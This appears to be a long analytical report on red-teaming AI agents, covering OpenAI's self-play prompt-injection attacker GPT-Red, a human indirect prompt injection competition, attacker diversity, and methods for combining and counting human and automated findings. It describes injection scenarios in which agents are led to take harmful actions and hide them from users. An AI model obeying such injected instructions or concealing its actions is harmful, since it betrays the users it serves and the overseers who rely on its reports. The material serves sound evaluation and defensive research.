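GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, which means getting an AI system to follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. The agent hijacking that CAISI tested is the indirect form, in which an attacker hides the instructions in data the agent reads.

OpenAI started with GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it by self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defenders improve by competing. Wallace and colleagues describe a cycle with five steps:

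1. The training program picks an ordinary task for one of the defenders, a place where the attacker may insert material, and a harmful goal.
2. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender, sees what happens and revises them.
3. The attacker submits one final attack. Automatic checks reject it if it breaks the rules, for instance by changing something that a real outsider could not reach.
4. The defender continues its task with the final attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if the harmful goal is achieved, and the defender earns one if it resists and completes its task.
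5. Training adjusts both models so that the behaviour that earned rewards becomes more likely.

As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, so the attacker has to find new ones. The training took about as much computing as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on one of its main GPT-5 models.

Being able to test drafts is a large advantage in itself. In a separate experiment, Wallace and colleagues found that an untrained attacker succeeded more often when it could learn from each reply before writing the next attack than when it used the same number of queries on independent attempts. The difference grew with the number of queries.

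### OpenAI's comparison with people

In July 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an internal copy of a public competition in indirect prompt injection. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. In its announcement, OpenAI reports success in 84% of scenarios for GPT-Red and 13% for people. The technical paper adds two results for GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker:

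| Attacker | Could test drafts on the target | Success against GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Yes, in the original competition | 13% |
| GPT-5.5, one attack | No | About the same as people |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | Well above people |
| GPT-Red | Yes | 84% |

GPT-Red also beat GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of test queries, so its lead over GPT-5.5 did not come only from trying more often. In ten other tasks, the goal was to make a coding agent leak data. The two models progressed through the easy ones at a similar rate, but GPT-5.5 then stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept succeeding.

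### What people achieved in the original competition

The human attacks came from the competition that the company Gray Swan ran and CAISI helped analyse. It lasted three weeks, had $40,000 in prizes and attracted 464 participants, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Participants attacked agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen.

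Each of the 41 scenarios specified the user's task, where the attacker could add material, and the harmful action the attacker had to cause. In one, the attack had to make an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that its user would miss the deadline. In most scenarios, the attack also had to make the agent hide what it had done from the user. A program checked the action, and a model judged the agent's reply. Participants could test and revise an attack before submitting it.

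The human success rate depends on what one counts. The scenario figures below leave out four scenarios from a pilot round:

| Measure | Human result |
|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded, all models | 3.2% (8,648 of 271,588) |
| Attempts that succeeded, most resistant model | 0.5% |
| Attempts that succeeded, least resistant model | 8.5% |
| Attacks sent for judging that succeeded, all models | 12.8% (8,648 of 67,634) |
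| Scenarios with at least one success, most resistant model | 35% (13 of 37) |
| Scenarios with at least one success, least resistant models | 100% |

Participants also varied widely, which the averages don't show. The 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity. One person contributed a family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. For a company that hires a few experts, the abilities of people like this matter more than those of the average entrant.

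### Why the size of the gap is uncertain

OpenAI's 13% seems too low to be the share of scenarios that people collectively broke. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues assembled a benchmark with at most nine successful attacks per model in each scenario. It contains 109 attacks that had succeeded against GPT-5.1, so people must have broken at least 13 scenarios. That would be about 32% even if GPT-5.1 had faced all 41.

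OpenAI does not explain how it calculated the 13%. The technical paper calls the measure "average ASR" (attack success rate) and describes replacing the human-written attack in each test environment with a new one from a model. The 13% may therefore be the average success rate of individual human attacks when OpenAI reran them on GPT-5.1. People may have written many of those attacks for other models. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones, and that a successful attack often failed when they repeated it on the same model.

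If this reading is right, OpenAI compared single human attacks with the product of an automated search. Suppose each human attack had an independent 13% chance of working. The chance of at least one success in 13 attempts would be:

1 − 0.87¹³ ≈ 84%

Real scenarios vary in difficulty, so people would probably need more than 13 attempts to match GPT-Red. The calculation still shows that a gap this wide could come largely from the number of attempts. GPT-5.5's result is consistent with this, because the model did about as well as people when it could submit only one attack and couldn't test it.

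The two sides also worked under different conditions. Participants spread their efforts over many models whose names the organisers had hidden, so they could not choose to specialise in GPT-5.1. The organisers added that model only for the last part of the competition, and it received fewer attempts than any other. GPT-Red, however, could concentrate on GPT-5.1. In training, GPT-Red often had access to how likely the target was to produce each piece of text, which is more informative than the reply alone.

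Neither side's full cost is known. The prizes came to less than $5 per successful human attack, but this leaves out the organisers' time and the cost of running the models. GPT-Red has no published cost per scenario, and training it was a very large one-off expense.

OpenAI's copy of the competition may also have differed from the original in the target's reasoning setting. In the original, people attacked GPT-5.1 with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Wallace and colleagues ran their later robustness tests, including some on this copy, with high reasoning. If they also used high reasoning here, they scored people's attacks against a different setup from the one those people had attacked.

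OpenAI did not test a mixed team or pool the two sets of successes. GPT-Red failed in 16% of the scenarios, so people could have added at most 16 percentage points to its total. If they had broken 32% of the scenarios, and their successes were independent of GPT-Red's, the pooled total would have been:

1 − 0.16 × 0.68 ≈ 89%

This would be only five points more than GPT-Red achieved alone, even with a human score more than twice the one OpenAI reported. When an automated attacker has nearly exhausted a fixed list, anyone else can add little.

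### The stronger attacker can change with the target

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On the same copy of the competition, GPT-Red then succeeded in less than 4% of its attempts against the new model. None of the stored human attacks succeeded, though one was mistakenly graded as a success. These results don't show whether people or GPT-Red would now find more failures, because GPT-5.6 was trained specifically to resist GPT-Red, and people wrote their attacks for older models and had no chance to adapt them.

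GPT-Red's score against GPT-5.1 is therefore weak evidence of how it would compare with people on GPT-5.6. Further training might make GPT-Red effective again, as it did for the ring attacker against KataGo. In a fair test on GPT-5.6, people would have time to study the model and GPT-Red would be trained against it.

Most companies also can't use GPT-Red, because OpenAI keeps it for internal work, so they have to compare their testers with an attacker they can buy or build. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one commercial option, Gray Swan's automated attacker Shade, which made up to 200 attempts per scenario against Reflection's model Beam.

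Few of Shade's attempts worked, but in several areas, including indirect prompt injection, it found at least one successful attack in most scenarios. In tests involving biological and chemical weapons, it broke fewer than half of the scenarios. An attacker that makes 200 independent attempts at each scenario needs only a 0.35% chance of success per attempt to break half of them. That is about a ninth of the average human rate in the competition, so an automated attacker can be effective even when few of its attempts succeed.

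Shade's training included attack methods that people had used on Gray Swan's competition platform. Its results are "models alone" in that nobody steers the search, but they still depend on earlier human discoveries. Reflection also warns against using the prompt injection results to rank models, partly because Shade had trained against Anthropic's Claude models. An automated attacker may look weak against one product only because it was trained against another.

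### Where the comparison has not been made

The competition allowed one attack per scenario, after which the agent worked alone, so it offers no evidence about attacks that develop over a long conversation. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on such attacks, on attacks that use images, and on getting models to give prohibited help. People may still find more failures in these areas, but GPT-Red's limited training does not prove it. GPT-Red did practise all three and can make images for its attacks.

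Another reason automated attackers have difficulty with new kinds of harm is that training by self-play needs a goal and a way to check whether the attacker has achieved it. When OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a real vending machine run by an AI agent, the researchers gave it a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three objectives. GPT-Red achieved all three, including getting the price of an expensive item reduced to 50 cents. The researchers did not test whether it would have thought of those objectives itself.

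The checks can also be wrong. Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers often exploited ambiguities in a rule or in the program that scored it. A person reading such a "success" might decide that the target had done nothing wrong. This matters when counting valid findings, because an attacker trained on a faulty check will learn to produce more false ones.

Local language and culture raise the same difficulty. OpenAI trained GPT-Red on tasks in several languages, but writing in a language is different from knowing what would offend or endanger people in a particular place. Bullwinkel and colleagues make a plausible case for using people for this work. Measuring the human advantage would require a test with scenarios and judges from the places concerned.

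Developers still pay for human work. Reflection had people write all 1,500 conversations in one of its safety tests, about half of them adversarial, and it is co-sponsoring a public competition to attack Beam and other models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such competitions show how defences hold up against attackers who keep changing their methods. A trained automated attacker that can adapt to each target now offers some of the same benefit, so the argument supports testing with adaptive attackers more than using people in particular.

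### How training for success narrows the attacks

An automated attacker can become more successful while its attacks become more alike. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this with two small open models, one attacking and one defending. The attacker was rewarded only for attacks that worked.

Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, before training and at intervals during it. Another model converted each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar attacks lie close together. The measure of diversity is:

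diversity retention = average distance between attacks after training ÷ average distance before training

Tava calculated the distances only between attacks written for the same request. A score of 1 means the attacks are as varied as before, and 0.75 means that a quarter of the variety has gone. In the table, first-try success is the share of the 26 requests for which the first attack worked:

| Run | Retention after 4 rounds | After 8 rounds | After 12 rounds | First-try success, before and after |
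|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 4%, 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0%, 58% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0%, 77% |

All three runs lost more than a third of their variety. Part of the loss may come from the attacks getting longer, because longer texts tend to score as more alike. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the runs kept 71%, 68% and 72% of their variety. Tava also chose to stop training after seeing variety fall, so the results may somewhat overstate the loss.

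A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), suggests that the reward is responsible for the narrowing. It compared an attacker facing a defender that kept learning with one facing a fixed defender. After 12 updates, retention was 0.89 against the learning defender and 0.50 against the fixed one. After 24 updates, the figures were 0.55 and 0.52, so the learning defender had delayed the narrowing but not prevented it.

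At the start of training, successful attacks were already more alike than attacks overall, so rewarding only success pushed the attacker towards a narrower range of attacks. Each arm had only one run, and Tava did not test a reward for variety, which would be the most direct way to confirm this explanation.

OpenAI saw a similar problem in early experiments, where attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so it trained GPT-Red against many defenders. Wallace and colleagues judged the resulting attacks to be very diverse from reading examples, but they give no measure like Tava's. The results from small models are a reason to measure GPT-Red's diversity, but they don't show that it is low.

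Less varied attacks do not necessarily find fewer failures. By the end of Tava's first study, at least one of the eight attacks worked for each of the 26 requests in all three runs. The narrower attacker was much better on this fixed list. Losing variety would matter more in an open search, where an attacker that keeps using one reliable method may never find a fault that needs a different one. Tava measured how similar the attacks were, not how many distinct faults they exposed, so the studies cannot show how many faults a narrow attacker leaves for people to find.

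### How to find out who is stronger on a given task

A red team can run a small pilot on its own product under the rules for a full trial, using the testers it would employ and the automated attacker it could run. Both sides should attack the same scenarios without seeing each other's results.

A pilot comparing people with automated attackers can be small if their success rates differ widely. If the true rates were 84% and 13%, having both attack the same ten scenarios would show a statistically significant difference about 85% of the time, even if the analysis treated the two sets of results as unrelated. Detecting a smaller gap takes far more scenarios, but a smaller gap also matters less when deciding which to rely on, because neither is clearly the better choice.

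The scenarios should cover different kinds of work. In this made-up pilot for the online shop, both sides break 15 of 30 scenarios:

| Kind of scenario | People | Automated attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Single questions about product listings | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Long conversations about returns | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Advice that depends on local safety rules | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The rows suggest using the automated attacker for product listings and people for local safety rules. For long conversations, the shop would need more data. The totals alone would suggest that the choice makes no difference, because they hide where each side is strong, as the averages do for Donahue and colleagues' doctor and algorithm.

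The team should run each winning attack several times on a fresh copy of the product, because one success may be luck. It should also repeat the pilot after a major change to the product or the attacker.

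## Letting people and models search separately and pooling the findings

When people and an automated attacker pool their findings, the weaker searcher can be worth including even if it finds far fewer failures, because it may find failures the stronger searcher tends to miss. In the diagnostic study by Zöller and colleagues, for example, doctors improved the results of models that were more accurate than the average doctor.

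### Why a weaker searcher can add more than a second run

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out the mathematics for software testing. Some faults are harder to find than others, and a fault that is hard for one method may be easy for another. Write a for the chance that people miss a particular failure, and b for the chance that the automated attacker misses it. If the two search separately, the chance that both miss that failure is a × b. Across all failures, this gives:

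share that both miss = average a × average b + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive if people and the attacker tend to miss the same failures. It is negative if the failures that are hard for one to find are easy for the other, in which case the two together miss fewer failures than their averages suggest.

When the same searcher runs twice, a and b are identical, so their covariance is the variance of a, which cannot be negative. The second run therefore finds fewer new failures than the average miss rate suggests, unless every failure is equally hard to find.

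Suppose the online shop's assistant has two equally common kinds of failure. Contextual failures depend on knowing the customer's situation, such as advice that breaks a local safety rule. Systematic failures, such as invented product ratings, turn up when somebody checks enough products. The table gives the share of each kind found, with made-up rates for the first two rows:

| Who searches | Contextual | Systematic | All failures |
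|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Automated attacker | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Two separate groups of people | 84% | 19% | 51.5% |
| Automated attacker, two independent runs | 36% | 96% | 66% |
| People and automated attacker | 68% | 82% | 75% |

People are the weaker searcher, but adding them raises the total to 75%, while a second run of the attacker raises it only to 66%. The formula gives the same results:

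- people and attacker both miss: 0.65 × 0.50 − 0.075 = 0.25
- both runs of the attacker miss: 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.09 = 0.34

This comparison treats a human search and an automated run as equally expensive. A third run would bring the attacker to 74% and a fourth to 79%, so in this example the human search is worthwhile only if it costs less than three extra runs.

The table assumes that each run of the attacker has an independent 20% chance of finding each contextual failure. If the attacker instead finds the same failures of both kinds every time, a second run adds nothing and the total stays at 50%. People and the attacker would still find 75% together, as long as people are equally likely to find the failures the attacker finds and the ones it misses within each kind. Real attackers probably fall between these two cases. A team can check by running its attacker twice and comparing the lists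 of failures.

Littlewood and colleagues tested the model on data from an experiment with computer science students. The students looked for faults in two simulated railway-signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. The results cover 27 students who read the code and 36 who ran tests on it. Each worked alone, and the figures for pairs are calculations from the individual results:

| Who searched | Share of faults missed |
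|---|---|
| One code reader | 42.6% |
| One tester | 48.3% |
| Two code readers | 24.4% |
| Two testers | 30.6% |
| One code reader and one tester | 18.9% |

The mixed pair missed the fewest faults, although testers were worse than code readers on average. Its miss rate was slightly lower than the 20.6% expected if there were zero covariance between the two methods' misses. One fault was missed by 94% of the testers but only 15% of the code readers, and another was missed by 28% of the testers and 81% of the code readers. All the searchers were human, so the experiment supports combining different search methods but doesn't show that people and AI models differ as much as code reading and testing do.

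### When the mix finds less

Small changes to the shop example make a second automated run the better choice:

| Case | Attacker, two runs | People and attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 66.0% | 75.0% |
| Four-fifths of failures are systematic | 84.0% | 79.2% |
| Attacker finds 50% of contextual failures instead of 20% | 85.5% | 81.0% |

In the second row, people are still much better than the attacker at finding contextual failures, but these are too rare to make up for the systematic failures a second attacker run would catch. The second run is the better addition once systematic failures make up more than about 70% of the total. In the third row, the two kinds are equally common again, but the attacker has improved. People still find more of the contextual failures, 60% against 50%, but the mix finds fewer failures overall than two attacker runs. Two runs find more than the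 mix once the attacker can find more than about 38% of contextual failures.

The covariance is negative in all three rows, so having different strengths is not enough to make a mixed pair better. Littlewood and colleagues found the same thing when they recalculated the railway results for a program in which half the faults, instead of a quarter, were of a kind that testers found more easily. Two testers would miss 19.2% of the faults and a mixed pair 19.4%. That calculation treats all faults of one kind as equally hard to find, which makes repeated searches look more effective than they are, so the mixed pair might miss fewer faults than the two testers in practice.

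They also proved that one run of each searcher misses fewer failures than two runs of either, provided that two runs of one would miss the same share as two runs of the other and that the searchers differ at all in what they find hard. They suggest giving the weaker method more time until the two are equal. If people are the weaker searcher in a red team, this could mean paying for many more hours of human testing, and spending that money on the attacking model instead might find more failures.

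The same reasoning applies if some failures matter more than others. Littlewood and colleagues give a second version of the formula that weights each fault by how often it makes the program fail in use. An organization could weight failures by severity instead, and people might then be worth including even if they find few additional failures.

### How much the findings overlap in practice

Outside experiments with planted faults, teams rarely know the chance of missing each failure, but they can count how many failures both searches found. Groß (2026) did this for Google's Project Zero security research team in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, which covers two tools Google uses to look for bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer, a program that feeds large numbers of randomly generated inputs to software to make it fail. BigSleep uses a language model to read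 new code and write a test for any bug it suspects.

The comparison covers April to September 2026, and the leader changes with the rule for counting:

| What counts | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without known duplicates | 37 | 45 |

The last row is the closest to a count of valid findings. Groß reports that the overlap in these six months was 25%, but warns that this method tends to underestimate it. A likely reason is that both tools search live code. Fuzzilli usually starts on new code within hours, and BigSleep runs once a day. If one tool reports a bug and a developer fixes it, the other tool can no longer find it. If the second report arrives before the fix, staff may mark it as a duplicate, which removes it from the count.

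Project Zero therefore ran separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 to estimate how many both tools could find, and put the overlap at about 60%. The lower figure depends partly on which tool found a bug first. A red team can prevent the order of discovery from affecting the overlap by leaving the product unchanged until both searches are over.

The value of the second tool depends heavily on which figure is used. If the percentages refer to all distinct vulnerabilities, then 25% means that the two lists of 45 and 37 share about 16, for a pooled total of 66, so Fuzzilli adds 21 to BigSleep's 45. At 60%, they share about 31, for a total of 51, and Fuzzilli adds only 6. Groß recommends using both tools but does not compare their costs, so we can't tell from the results whether the money would have been better spent on more runs of BigSleep.

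Both of these searchers are machines, so the comparison is not evidence that people add anything, but it does show that a strong language model can miss faults that a different kind of search finds. The reverse is also true. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* reports that Gondar, which uses language-model agents, exploited 35 of 46 vulnerabilities that the fuzzer Jazzer had missed.

A second language model may find failures that the first misses. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which the company Echo had three models look for vulnerabilities in the same three software projects. After Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, 121 potential issues remained. Of these, 100 were found by just one model, 20 by two and one by all three. The searches cost $303 with Claude Mythos 5.1, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3,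 and the cheapest model still found valid issues that the other two missed.

These results make it harder to show that people are needed, because a second model might supply the variety that people are supposed to bring, for $22. But the models may have disagreed partly by chance. Two runs of the same model can also produce different lists, and Mitchell gives no figures for repeated runs. A red team that wants to know what people add should compare their findings with those from a second run of its automated attacker and from a run of a different automated attacker.

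There is less evidence about overlap when the target is a chatbot. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) reports that attacks written by a model exposed kinds of failure that people had not found in an earlier manual test. This supports using both, but the two searches were separate campaigns, so the result doesn't show how many of the same failures both would have found on the same target.

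### Ten professionals and an AI agent on one network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) directly compares people and AI agents searching separately. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system. The target was a university network of about 8,000 machines, not an AI system. Ten professionals each received $2,000 and had up to ten hours of active work. Several AI agents searched the same network, including two versions of ARTEMIS, which the researchers built to coordinate many agents at once.

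The ten people found 49 distinct valid vulnerabilities between them. Most of the people found the same two, but most of the other vulnerabilities were each found by only one or two people. The better version of ARTEMIS submitted 11 findings, nine of them valid. It came second overall on a score that rewarded severity and technical difficulty, although two people each found 13 valid vulnerabilities.

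The study gives no pooled total, but its appendix lists every finding by title, which makes a rough count possible. Of the better ARTEMIS version's nine valid findings:

- Three clearly match something on the human list, such as default passwords on servers' remote-management systems.
- Four have no counterpart there. They concern a smart-lighting controller, an environmental monitor, the servers that look up internet addresses, and file servers that were open to anyone and hosted malware.
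- Two are too vaguely titled to match with confidence.

The pooled total is therefore between 53 and 55. Counting the same weakness on two servers twice would raise the maximum to 56, because ARTEMIS got into an older server that no human accessed.

One agent thus added between four and seven findings to what ten people had found, about as many as an eleventh professional would have added, or slightly more. The ten people submitted 69 valid reports. Eight people found one of the two common vulnerabilities and six found the other, which leaves about 55 reports for the remaining 47 vulnerabilities. Roughly 40 of those vulnerabilities must have had a single finder, so each person found about four that nobody else did. The agent cost $59 an hour, or about $590 for ten hours, less than a third of what each professional received.

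These results support adding an agent to a human team, but they can't show whether people were worth adding to the agent. The people found more than 40 vulnerabilities that this version of ARTEMIS missed, but their combined pay of $20,000 would have paid for more than 30 ten-hour runs, and nobody knows how many vulnerabilities those would have found. The agent's hourly cost also excludes the human supervision it needed. The study covered only one network and ten people, so results could easily differ elsewhere.

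Two examples show why people and agents missed different things. Eight of the ten people found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a web page. ARTEMIS missed it because it had trouble with graphical interfaces, and it reported some minor faults on the same system instead. On an older server, the encryption was so outdated that modern browsers wouldn't load the page, and the people gave up. ARTEMIS got in using the command line.

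Differences like these can disappear quickly. The agents used models from 2025, and newer models that operate graphical interfaces better may no longer miss the Windows machine. The researchers gave one version of ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities that people had found but it had missed. It then found each of them at least once, which suggests it had missed them more because it didn't know where to look than because it lacked the technical skill.

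### Estimating what everyone missed

Overlap can also help a team estimate how many failures neither side found. Biologists use a method called capture–recapture to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them, release them and later catch another batch. If a fifth of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

In a red team, the failures that people find are the marked fish, and the automated attacker makes the second catch. If the searches are independent, then:

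estimated total = people's findings × attacker's findings ÷ overlap

Suppose people find 20 failures, the automated attacker finds 42, and 8 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 42 ÷ 8, or 105 failures. Together they have found 54 distinct failures, so about 51 remain to be found. The estimate is unstable when the overlap is small. With 6 shared failures, the estimate would be 140, and with 10 it would be 84.

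The team must check the findings before estimating the total, because two searchers seldom report the same false alarm, and false alarms on only one list inflate the estimate. If 12 of the attacker's 42 findings were false and none of those was on both lists, the correct estimate would be 20 × 30 ÷ 8, or 75, instead of 105. The estimate also depends on which findings count as duplicates. In the study by Lin and colleagues, the 49 human findings and the agent's nine had between two and five in common, depending on the matching rule, so the estimated total ranges from 220 down to 88.

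A more serious problem is that people and models may not miss failures independently. Consider two products, each with 200 failures, 100 of one kind and 100 of another. On both, people find 70 failures and the automated attacker finds 100. On the first product they have opposite strengths, as in the earlier shop example. On the second, both find the first kind much easier than the second:

| | Opposite strengths | Shared weakness |
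|---|---|---|
| People find (first kind, second kind) | 60, 10 | 60, 10 |
| Attacker finds (first kind, second kind) | 20, 80 | 80, 20 |
| Overlap | 20 | 50 |
| Distinct failures found | 150 | 120 |
| Estimated total | 350 | 140 |
| True total | 200 | 200 |
| Estimated number missed | 200 | 20 |
| True number missed | 50 | 80 |

When people and models share a weakness, the easy failures appear on both lists, and the large overlap suggests that the search is almost complete. The team would believe that 20 failures remained when there were really 80. When people and models have opposite strengths, the team would overestimate how many failures remain. The estimated total is too low when the covariance in Littlewood and colleagues' formula is positive, and too high when it is negative.

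In the extreme case, some failures are invisible to both sides. Adding 100 of them to either product would not change any observed count, so the estimate would stay the same. Logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules of how it should behave, show how this can happen. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Two tools that detect only crashes will both miss a program that does the wrong thing without crashing.

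People and models can share a blind spot even if they search very differently. If one judge checks both sets of findings and cannot recognise a subtly wrong dosage, the error will not be counted, whichever side finds it. Working through the same list of scenarios also keeps both sides from searching outside it.

With lists of findings from three or more searchers, statisticians can estimate some of the dependence between searchers by looking at which pairs share findings, but a failure that everyone misses still appears on no list. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets out six conditions for using capture–recapture on incomplete records of what AI agents have done, and it cites earlier uses in software inspections and in security audits by language models.

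Planted faults can help show whether people and the automated attacker tend to miss the same things. Suppose the shop plants 20 faults, and people miss 12 and the automated attacker misses 8. If their misses were unrelated, they would both miss about the same 5 faults (0.6 × 0.4 × 20). If they both miss the same 7, they probably find the same faults hard, and the capture–recapture estimate for the natural failures is likely to be too low. With only 20 faults, the difference between 5 and 7 could be luck, so the shop would need to plant more or combine results from several products. The check also covers only the kinds of fault someone thought to plant.

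## Giving human testers a model that suggests attacks

Testers who get suggestions from a model usually find failures faster than testers working alone. Experiments since 2021 have found this with crowdworkers, contractors and students. But the main experiments didn't test the model attacking by itself, so they can't show whether a tester and a model together do better than the model alone.

### Students testing a shopping assistant

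In February 2026, Park and colleagues ran the most direct test. Their 71 participants were students on one university course, and most had never done red teaming. Each student attacked a shopping assistant for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without it. About half had the help first, so practice should not have favoured either condition. The students chose their own products and tried to find as many failures as they could.

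The help came from Park and colleagues' own system, which included a suggestion model, a failure detector and a report writer. The student entered a product, an imaginary shopper and a kind of failure, and the suggestion model proposed three probes (test messages). Each probe used a different strategy, such as asking for product specifications that the assistant has no way of knowing. The student could send, edit or ignore each suggestion.

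| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Probes sent | 248 | 310 |
| Successful probes | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Students with at least one success | 9 | 32 |
| Strategies tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Kinds of product tried per student | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Kinds of failure targeted per student | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Thirty students had a higher success rate with help, six had a lower one, and the other 35 had no success in either condition. The students spent about 14 hours testing in each condition, and averaged one reported success every 77 minutes without help and every 17 minutes with it. Sending more probes explains little of the improvement, because they sent only 25% more with help but reported more than four times as many successes.

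The students decided for themselves whether an attack had worked, and GPT-5.2 extracted each student's conclusion from their notes and final report. No one who was blind to the condition judged the conversations. In the assisted condition, the students had also seen the detector's verdict, and a model had usually written the final report.

Differences in judgement alone could therefore produce a large gap in reported failure rates. Suppose the assistant truly failed on 10% of the probes in both conditions. Students working alone who noticed 44% of the failures and raised no false alarms would report a rate of 4.4%. Students with a detector who noticed every failure but also counted 7.2% of the acceptable replies as failures would report 16.5%.

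That is an extreme case, but something besides better suggestions may also have raised the success rate. Probes that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time in the assisted condition and 4.4% in the unassisted one, a difference that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004). The students may have learned from the suggestions, as several of them said. The detector may also have pointed out real failures that they would have missed, or persuaded them to count acceptable replies as failures. Only the first two would benefit a red team. Park and colleagues recommend that experts judge the conversations without knowing which condition they came from, which would help to separate these explanations.

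Individual students also tried a wider range of strategies with help, partly because they sent more probes. The number of strategies per probe hardly changed (about 0.7 in both conditions). The group as a whole gained less, because the 71 students together tried every strategy and every kind of failure on the researchers' lists with or without help. Help did spread the strategies among more students, raising the median number of users per strategy from 10 to 21.5.

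A company with one or two testers would benefit more from a model that suggests attacks than a company with 71 would. The lists of 12 strategies and eight kinds of failure are also coarse, and Park and colleagues did not count distinct failures. The assisted group may have found new failures of familiar kinds, or the same few failures more often.

### What the model might have found alone

The nearest thing to a score for the model is the success rate of the probes it wrote. Of the 71 students, 33 used only generated probes, 21 used none and 17 used both kinds:

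| Who wrote the probe, with AI help available | Successes | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 34 of 178 | 19.1% | 14.0% to 25.5% |
| Student | 17 of 132 | 12.9% | 8.2% to 19.7% |

The difference between the two rows could be chance (p = 0.165). Still, the table shows no sign that the students' own probes raised the team's success rate, which was 16.5% overall.

The 19.1% success rate doesn't measure the model alone, because the students set up each scenario, chose among the suggestions and judged the replies. Their choices may have raised the rate above what a random sample of generated probes would achieve. But a program can send far more probes than a student can. To match the team's 51 successes, it would need 267 probes at a 19.1% success rate, or about 1,070 if the students' choices had quadrupled the rate. It could send that many in much less than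 14 hours, although many of the successes might be duplicates and somebody would have to check them.

The experiment therefore shows that AI help made inexperienced testers more productive by their own account, but not that the testers improved on the AI. The researchers could easily have added a model-only arm by sending the model's suggestions to the shopping assistant automatically and mixing the replies with the others for blind judging.

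People might have added most by finding faults that the model could not recognise. The suggestion model, the detector and the shopping assistant all ran on versions of Gemini 2.5, so they may have shared blind spots. Counting the distinct failures that came only from student-written probes would have tested this.

### Earlier experiments with assisted attackers

The idea of helping human attackers with a model predates ChatGPT. In *Models in the Loop* (2021), Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages and highlight the correct answers. In the adversarial settings, the workers earned a bonus for each question that a question-answering model got wrong. Some workers had an assistant, a second model that suggested questions and sometimes answers, which they could accept, change or reject. Three other workers checked each question, so a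 confusing or unanswerable one did not count as a success.

Bartolo and colleagues assigned workers at random to one of 20 settings and collected 2,000 valid questions in each. The last column below gives the median time per validated success:

| Setting | Questions the target got wrong | Time per success |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant, no bonus for fooling the target | 0.63% | 192 minutes |
| No assistant, bonus | 1.86% | 81 minutes |
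| Suggested questions, bonus (nine settings) | 2.25% to 6.30% | 21 to 58 minutes |
| Suggested questions and answers, bonus (six settings) | 2.90% to 9.53% | 11 to 37 minutes |
| Suggested questions that the target did badly on, no bonus | 4.02% | 29 minutes |

All 15 assisted settings with a bonus beat the unassisted one, but the gain depended heavily on which suggestions the workers saw. When an assistant trained on ordinary, non-adversarial questions offered those to which it assigned the highest probability, workers fooled the target 2.25% of the time, barely more than without help. The rate rose to 4.66% when the researchers' program first tried the assistant's questions on the target and offered workers the ones the target answered worst.

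The workers in the last row of the table had no incentive to fool the target and could not see its answers, yet they fooled it more than twice as often as unassisted workers who were trying to. Much of the attack must therefore have come from the assistant and the program that selected its suggestions. The workers probably contributed most by making sure that the questions were valid. Bartolo and colleagues did not measure how many of the suggestions were already valid, so we don't know how much the workers added to them.

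Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, gave contractors a different kind of help. The target was a filter meant to block story passages in which a character gets hurt, and the contractors had to write an injury that it would let through. Their tool highlighted the words that most affected the filter's score and suggested replacements. The table shows the average time to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals:

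| Target | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 13 minutes (12 to 14) |
| Filter retrained on earlier attacks | 44 minutes (31 to 67) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

The tool cut the time by about 35% on the original filter and 41% on the retrained one, so it remained useful as the target got harder to fool. The contractors also found the work much less frustrating with the tool.

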